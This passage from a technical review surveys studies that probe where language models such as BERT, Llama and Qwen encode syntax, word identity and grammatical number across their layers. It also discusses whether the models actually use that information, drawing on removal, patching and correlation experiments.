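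The study then examined whether the layer at which large-scale structure appears is related to BERT's grammatical errors. It used 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base assigned a higher probability to the correct version in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. When BERT-base made a mistake, the large-scale structure tended to appear at an earlier layer than when it chose correctly. In BERT-large, it tended to appear later. The paper concludes that there is an optimal range of layers for connecting the verb to the other phrases. The evidence for this is weak, because the models made only 16 and 17 errors and the pattern was reversed between them.

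### From BERT to Llama 3.1

BERT and GPT-2 are small by current standards, and newer models were trained on far more text. Li and Subramani (2025) therefore compared 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. The October 2025 version of the paper, *Echoes of BERT*, covered eight linguistic tasks in English and reported that the old hierarchy persists in current models, with syntax in the early layers, semantics and entities in the middle, and discourse (connections in meaning across a text) in the later ones.

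The July 2026 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2026) focuses on two properties of individual words in six languages. Lexical identity is which dictionary word a form belongs to, and inflection covers features such as tense and number. "Walked" and "walk" have the same lexical identity, while "walked" and "jumped" have the same inflection. Inflection is easy to decode with a linear probe at every layer, while lexical identity is clear in the early layers and becomes weaker with depth.

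In the 2025 text, linear probes identified 80 to 100% of dictionary words in the first layers. Accuracy then fell from 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-large and from 95% to 25% in the Turkish models, but was still 60 to 80% in the top layers of the Russian models. For inflection, accuracy was 90 to 100% at all layers in most languages and 85 to 92% in Turkish.

Probes with a hidden layer recovered word identity more accurately than linear probes, and their accuracy declined less with depth. Some of the information therefore remains in the upper layers in a form that a linear probe cannot use. This fits the earlier result for RoBERTa, whose upper layers appeared to lose part-of-speech information mainly because word identity was no longer easy to extract from them.

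Li and Subramani report that lexical identity becomes progressively harder to read in later layers across all the types of model they tested, including BERT. This fits less well with de Vries and colleagues' explanation of BERT's final layers. If these layers turned general representations back into specific words, lexical identity should become easier to read again near the top. A decline is less surprising in a model that processes text from left to right, because its final layers have to predict the next word rather than the current one.

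A probe can often predict inflection from the embedding alone, because many word forms reveal it, as "walked" does through its ending. Residual connections can then pass this information upward, so the flat profile for inflection does not show that every layer processes inflection. An expected layer would be of little use for such a task, because there would be almost no gain over the lexical baseline to average.

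The geometry of the vectors can also change without a matching change in what a probe can decode. In some of the 25 models, one or two directions account for nearly all the variation between vectors in the middle layers, while the variation is spread over more directions in the bottom and top layers. Li and Subramani report that probe accuracy remains high in the middle layers, but that altering the vectors there is less effective at changing the model's output.

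### Depth profiles that rise and fall

Several studies of newer models suggest that the upper layers do something other than add a new level of analysis, as each stage of a traditional pipeline does. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) examined five families of left-to-right models, including GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.2, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It proposes four stages of processing. Probing accuracy rises in the second. In the third, the model converts the features it has built into next-token predictions, and in the fourth it removes features that would only add noise to the prediction.

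If this account is right, falling probe scores in the top layers are a normal result of predicting the next token, and they are not evidence that the model works as a pipeline that handles these labels in its lower layers.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compared what each layer adds with the vector it receives in the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, with a clear break between the halves, and skipping them had a much smaller effect. The study did not probe for linguistic labels, but it supports the earlier caution that equal steps in layer number need not represent equal amounts of processing.

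Other differences between models also appear in the late layers. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to recognise what kind of task a prompt contained. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became decodable earlier than others. This broad order was similar across the models, but in Mistral-7B accuracy dropped in the late layers. The evidence is limited, because the study used only 215 prompts for 16 categories, about 13 each, and the categories are not linguistic labels.

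### Which results recur

The results are less general than one might expect from the number of studies. *The Grammar of Transformers*, which reviewed 337 articles published up to July 2025, found that 30% of all results concern BERT, and 58% concern BERT or its variants. English is the only language covered in 69% of the articles and is included in 91%. Of the studies, 59% test only models that read in both directions, 28% test only left-to-right models, and 13% compare the two. Agreement among ten studies of BERT is therefore weaker evidence about language models in general than agreement among ten studies of different models.

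In 56 studies, the reviewers could identify the layers where a probe found syntax most readily available, most often the middle ones. They note that these studies usually found stronger evidence of syntax there but did not rule it out elsewhere, and that the boundary between middle and upper layers varies from study to study. They favour the view that the layers transform information gradually and with overlap, rather than in a strict pipeline. Their tally covers the layers where syntax is easiest to read, and Kunz and Kuhlmann found that these can be several layers above those where the scores improve most.

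Counting results on syntax alone cannot show whether models encode meaning in later layers than syntax. The review found much less research on topics between syntax and meaning, such as coreference, than on parts of speech or sentence structure. The number of probing studies of bidirectional models also fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, so there are fewer new results to compare directly with those from 2019.

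The table sorts the main findings by how well they hold when researchers change the model, labels or probe.

| Finding | Does it recur? |
|---|---|
| Large gains in the first few layers | Yes, in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, even for coreference |
| Coreference later than other tasks | Yes, in the same three models and roughly in Dutch, though current models have had less testing |
| Syntax easiest to read in the middle layers | Often, but much of the evidence comes from BERT and its variants |
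| Weaker single-layer scores near the top | Often, but not for inflection, and the size of the fall depends on the model and its training |
| A fixed order of entities, dependencies and semantic roles | No, their averages are too close together in the compression results |
| Semantic labels in higher layers than syntactic ones | Depends on the labels, since FrameNet and VerbNet probes use lower layers for verbs |
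| Phrases before the structure of the whole sentence | In BERT but not in GPT-2 |
| Heavy reliance on the embeddings in XLNet | Doubtful, because short vectors at layer 0 can produce the same weights |

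## Tests of whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can succeed on a label that has no effect on the model's output, because the output may depend on other directions in the vector than the probe does. Suppose a model gives each candidate word $w$ the score $e_w \cdot h$, where $e_w$ is a fixed vector for the word and $h$ is the hidden vector, and a probe finds grammatical number along a direction $u$ of length 1. Subtracting that direction leaves $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, and the score of each word changes by

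$$e_w \cdot h - e_w \cdot h' = (u \cdot h)(e_w \cdot u)$$

If $u$ is at right angles to all the word vectors, $e_w \cdot u$ is zero for every word $w$ and no score changes, even if the probe is right every time. A direction in a lower layer has no effect if none of the later layers respond to it.

Residual connections can carry information that the model doesn't use up to higher layers, and a probe may also pick up a feature that only correlates with the label. To test whether the model uses what a probe finds, researchers have changed the model's training data, vectors or layers, or compared probe scores with the model's behaviour.

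### Properties that the training task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which a chosen property was useless for the task, then probed the models for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For tense, they kept only the sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help the model choose an answer. They built one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects, and trained comparison models on the same number of ordinary pairs.

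The table gives the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense in a model trained on the full dataset fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Holding tense constant still made almost no difference with random vectors (63.1% compared with 63.8%).

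They then built an artificial task to find out whether a network also encodes pure noise. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In half of the strings, they inserted a *c* at a random later position, where it did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, although these solved the main task equally well, so spare capacity may be one reason irrelevant information survives.

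The rules that sorted sentences into the controlled datasets matched an established benchmark's labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so the past-tense set probably contained some sentences in other tenses. The study tested recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, but no transformers. It shows that a property can be decodable without being needed for the task, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores tense or number, which are useful for filling in missing words. If the probes had fallen to chance on the models trained on the controlled datasets, this would have suggested that networks encode such properties only when they help with the training task.

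### Removing a label from the vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested BERT directly by deleting a label from its vectors and measuring how much worse it became at predicting words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the frozen vectors.
2. Project the vectors onto the directions that the classifier does not use. For a classifier with a single weight vector $\theta$, this means replacing $h$ with $h' = \left(I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right) h$.
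3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned vectors to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy at predicting words.

For example, if $\theta = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $h = (2,\ 1)$, then $\theta \cdot h = 2$ and $h' = (0.8,\ -0.6)$. The classifier's score for $h'$ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so it can no longer predict the label from $h'$. The repetition is necessary because a second classifier can often predict the same label from other directions.

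Any large change to the vectors could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. Only harm beyond what the random removal causes counts as evidence that BERT uses the label. The next table shows their results for the top layer of BERT-base when no word in the sentence is masked. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

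| Label | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after removing the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
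| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a decodable label that the output does not depend on. A probe finds them with 83 to 85% accuracy, but removing them slightly improves word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

They conclude that dependencies, parts of speech and entities are all important for predicting words. The evidence is good for parts of speech and entities but weak for dependencies. Removing the dependency labels meant removing 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy almost as much, so only about 5 of the 87 points lost are specific to dependencies. When they repeated the test on masked words, the procedure removed practically everything, and accuracy was 4.67% for both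 the dependency removal and the random removal.

Removal can also damage features that correlate with the label. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues added the correct label back to the cleaned vectors and trained a new output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, so the missing label was enough to explain the damage. For dependencies, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which means the procedure had also removed other information BERT uses.

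Across the six labels, probe accuracy showed no correlation with the loss in word prediction (p = 0.87). But this test used the total loss, which depends heavily on how many directions the procedure removed. The rank correlation calculated from the table is 0.58 when only the loss beyond that caused by random removal is counted. With six labels, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so there are too few labels to determine whether probe accuracy and importance are related. The result for phrase boundaries does not depend on this correlation.

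The damage also varies greatly by part of speech. Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from the vectors of masked words and measured BERT's accuracy on each one separately. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Knowing the part of speech narrows the choice to a few words for a determiner, but to thousands for a noun. After the removal, BERT often replaced grammatical words with content words, for example predicting "rotate" instead of "and".

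### Removal at each layer

Elazar and colleagues then removed label information from one layer at a time and ran the later layers on the result. For masked words, removing parts of speech did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, and removing entities did the most at layer 4. Removing phrase boundaries made little difference at the top but did the most harm in layers 5 to 7. For unmasked words, removing parts of speech or entities did the most harm at layer 11, where the losses were 41 and 31 points larger than with the random control.

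The layers where removing part-of-speech information most affects the model differ from those where a probe does best. For masked words, a probe can identify the part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing this information already does great harm at layer 3. For unmasked words, the probe is over 80% accurate at every layer, but removal matters most near the top.

Elazar and colleagues see the result for unmasked words as partly contradicting the 2019 pipeline, which placed parts of speech in the early layers. The two findings are compatible, because the expected layer measures where a label becomes easier to extract, and later layers of BERT may still depend on a label that became available much earlier. Their claim that removing a property shows which layers are responsible for processing it is also too strong. If removal at layer 11 lowers performance, the computation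 above that layer depends on information in its vectors, but that information may have come from much lower layers.

A null result in one layer is ambiguous too, because later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. When Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information about unmasked words from any of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Deletions in the upper half lowered it by 17 to 46 points. The procedure removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the later layers, which are nonlinear, may recover the label from what remains. If removal has no effect, the model can do without the linear form of the label at that layer, but it may still use the label.

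### Where BERT uses grammatical number

When a model is tested on predicting words in general, we can't tell which predictions should depend on a label. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a task that BERT cannot solve without the label under study. The researchers masked the verb in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and checked whether BERT gave "goes" a higher probability than "go". To do this, BERT has to carry the number of "boy" to the verb's position. They then removed number information from either the subject noun or the masked verb, using the same method as Elazar and colleagues.

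The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT-base lost.

| Layer | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the masked verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing equally many random directions cost at most 1 point in any layer above layer 0.

Number is decodable at some layers where removing it has no effect. A linear probe can identify the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but removing this information has no effect from layer 9 on. At the masked verb, number becomes almost fully decodable by about layer 7, but removing it hurts performance only from layer 9 on. When it is removed earlier, BERT can presumably recover it from the rest of the sentence, so the lack of an effect at the verb's early layers does not mean the information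 is irrelevant.

Lasri and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate probe can find directions the model barely uses. A single probe trained on both nouns and unmasked verbs predicted number perfectly, even for masked verbs. But removing its directions from the masked verb had little effect on BERT's choice of verb, while removing the directions found by a probe trained on masked verbs greatly impaired it. Removing directions learned from verbs made no difference at the noun, and vice versa. BERT therefore uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs, although one classifier can decode both.

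To trace how information about the noun's grammatical number reaches the verb, they blocked attention between chosen positions. Blocking the verb's attention to the noun lowered the score by only about 10 points, even when the block covered several layers. Blocking attention to the noun from every position lowered it by up to 40 points, with the largest effect when the block covered layers 2 to 8. Most of the information therefore passes through other words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes similar results by Hao and Linzen (2023), who found that the encoding BERT uses for the subject's number is located at the subject in early layers, across many positions in the middle layers and mainly at the verb in later ones. An edge probe reads only the labelled spans, so it misses information held at other positions.

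Number agreement is unusually easy to test because it has two possible values and the test depends on almost nothing else. Such a test is harder to find for a semantic role or an entity type. *Language Models as Models of Language* therefore describes the evidence from interventions on syntactic features as preliminary.

### Fine-tuning with fewer layers

Further training for a practical task may also make a label unnecessary to the model. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the words in a passage that answer a question (SQuAD), and full dependency parsing. They compared edge probing results before and after this training, then tested how many layers each task needs.

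Fine-tuning hardly changed the edge-probing scores. Across the eight linguistic tasks and three fine-tuned models, the changes ranged from a loss of 2.9 points (semantic roles after SQuAD) to a gain of 4.4 (constituents after parsing). Many of these changes were no larger than the variation between training runs. By comparison, probes on layer 0 of the original model scored 5.8 to 20.7 points below those on the full model. Description-length probes gave similar results, so for most tasks the labels had not become harder to extract.

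These probes could combine all the layers, so they could still predict a label from the lower layers even if the top layers carried less information about it. This may explain why Fayyaz and colleagues, who probed each layer separately, found that training on MNLI removed linguistic information from the top layers.

Merchant and colleagues used two further tests to find out which layers matter for the tasks. In partial freezing, they kept the lowest layers fixed and trained only the rest. In truncation, they deleted the upper layers and trained what remained.

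| Task | Partial freezing | Truncation |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Little loss as long as the top two layers can change | Three layers come close to the full model |
| SQuAD | A clear loss when only three or fewer layers can change | Five layers come close to the full model |
| Dependency parsing | Accuracy falls soonest as more layers are frozen | Needs more layers than the other two tasks |

If three layers are nearly enough for MNLI, most of its examples do not require the other nine, even though linguistic labels can still be decoded from those layers. Merchant and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned model could use richer features but relies on simple heuristics. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that the upper layers are unnecessary. The truncated model is trained separately and may learn a different solution, so its success does not show that the full model ignores its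 upper layers.

Freezing is also an indirect test of use. A frozen layer still processes every sentence, and the layers above can use all of its output. If freezing a layer does no harm, the layer did not have to change, but the model may still depend on it heavily.

The parsing result shows that an edge-probing score can reveal little about a complete task. The edge probe labeled dependencies with an F1 of 95.5% on the original BERT-base, yet parsing required changes deeper in the network than the other two tasks. Merchant and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that a full tree needs additional layers. The edge probe's task is also easier than parsing because the probe is given the correct spans.

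### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models relied on the syntax that probes find, those with better probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this prediction on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and RoBERTa. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, and the model succeeds if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

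The researchers trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree. Two learn the distance between words in the tree, and the third predicts each word's parent, the word it depends on. For each model, they took the probe from the layer where it did best on news text and applied it to the grammatical BLiMP sentences. None of the three probes significantly predicted overall accuracy on the benchmark. The lowest p-value was 0.117, for the simpler distance probe, and the p-value for the parent probe was 0.998.

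Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that probing does not predict grammatical performance at all is too strong for the distance probe. That probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.57, even when related models are treated as independent. The study therefore rules out a close relationship but not a moderate one.

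Of the 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, which concerns words such as "himself" and "themselves", showed a significant relationship, with the two distance probes predicting accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because a control probe trained on a task without syntax, recovering the similarity of static word vectors, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms. General differences in the quality of the models' vectors can evidently produce such correlations.

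They also compared probe and model sentence by sentence. In four difficult sets, they checked whether the probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of these sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong only 40 to 60% of the time. This figure depends partly on how often the probe and the model each succeed. If a model solves every pair and the probe finds the link in half of the sentences, they agree 50% of the time, whether or not the model uses the link. A second comparison, which avoids this problem, tested whether a model's average probe score was significantly higher on the pairs it got right than on those it got wrong. This was true for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

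Because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene in the models, the lack of correlation has several possible explanations. The models may not use the structure that the probes recover, or may use only a small part of it, whereas the probe score covers the whole tree. A model may also solve many pairs with simpler cues. A strong correlation would not have shown that the models use the structure either, since better training could improve both measures for unrelated reasons.

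### When the probe succeeds and the model fails

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, compared a probe's answers with the model's behaviour on the same questions. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. A model that always picks the nearest noun gets "told" right and "promised" wrong. The benchmark has 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

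Lu and colleagues measured accuracy in three ways for seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4 families. They asked the model a question, applied the model's own output layer to the vectors of earlier layers to check which name scored higher, and used a linear probe. Averaged over all sentences, the probe was at least as accurate as the output layer in all seven models, and the output layer was at least as accurate as the answers. The largest gap was for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on sentences of the "promised" type, where the model answered 25% correctly and a probe on its vectors reached 90%.

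They interpret this as evidence that models encode who is meant to leave but fail to use that information. For the small models, the probe may instead have learned which answer goes with which verb, since all eight German sentences of the "promised" type use the same verb and some of the other verbs also repeat. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs absent from their training data, accuracy on this type of sentence fell only slightly in Qwen3-14B, the largest model, from 95.8% to 94.4%, but dropped sharply in the other six.

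That makes Qwen3-14B the best test of the claim, but its answers depend strongly on how the researchers ask. The table shows its accuracy on the "promised" type.

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better paraphrase | 58.3 |
| Answering a question | 79.2 |
| Choosing between two options, averaged over both orders | 93.8 |
| Choosing a label, averaged over both orders | 95.8 |
| Best linear probe | 100.0 |

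Lu and colleagues rule out the order of the options as an explanation because Qwen3-0.6B scored only 50 to 56% overall even after they balanced it. But in Qwen3-14B, the balanced formats nearly close the gap. Another scoring method gave only 50%, so the model doesn't use the information reliably, but a single prompt is a poor test of whether it can use it. The probe's 100% is also the best result from many layers and combinations of tokens, and it covers only 24 sentences of this type.

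They also tried steering Qwen3-0.6B by adding the probe's direction to its vectors, but no answer in the sets they tracked changed at any strength they tried. They also used activation patching, replacing a sentence's vectors at one layer with those from another sentence, and measured how often this corrected a wrong answer. They subtracted the corrections that also occurred with vectors from a sentence with the wrong answer.

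In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or near the layer where the probe was most accurate. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers later, at layer 26 instead of 16 in one and layer 27 instead of 17 in the other. Patching at the later layer corrected an additional 37% of wrong answers in the smaller model and 19% in the larger one.

The result fits the idea that information becomes decodable well before it can affect the output, but the gap of ten layers is uncertain. For the "promised" sentences in the smaller instruction-tuned model, the best probe was at layer 19, which would reduce the gap to seven layers. In Qwen3-14B, the probes did well at every layer from 12 to 25, so the exact location of the peak is not very informative.

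Steering can fail even if the model uses the label. A direction estimated from 48 sentences may be inaccurate, or later layers may respond only to combined changes at several positions. In the middle layers where Li and Subramani found steering less effective despite accurate probes, the added vector may also be small compared with the few directions that dominate there.

### Predicting the vectors from the labels

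A probe score also doesn't show how much of a vector a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the usual direction and predicted the model's vectors from linguistic features. Their encoding probe is a linear regression whose inputs include the part of speech, the dependency label and a static vector for each word. They measured the share of the variation in the model's vectors that the regression fails to explain:

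$$U = \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{total squared variation}} = 1 - R^2$$

They measured the contribution of each group of features by refitting the regression without it and calculating the increase in $U$. If all features together leave 40% of the variation unexplained, and removing syntax raises this to 45%, syntax contributes 5 points that the other features cannot replace. This puts the contributions of different features on the same scale, unlike accuracies on different probing tasks.

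In BERT-base, syntax and word identity contributed independently, and word identity contributed more. This is evidence that probes for syntax do not succeed only by recognising words. But Shen and colleagues counted a word's position and sentence length as syntactic features. BERT adds position information to its vectors at the start, so part of the contribution of syntax may only reflect word order.

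Their clearest result comes from wav2vec2, an audio model they trained to recognise speakers. A conventional probe could still identify speech sounds from the model's top layers with accuracy well above the baseline. But leaving the sounds out of the regression hardly affected its ability to predict the vectors in those layers, while leaving out the speaker's identity removed nearly all of that ability.

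This method does not test whether the model uses a feature either, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because it only measures associations. A feature with a tiny contribution can still determine the output if later layers amplify its direction, and a feature with a large contribution may have no effect. A contribution of zero would mean that the feature adds nothing to a linear prediction from the other features in the regression. The feature could still be present in a nonlinear form, or overlap too closely with another feature for the regression to separate them.
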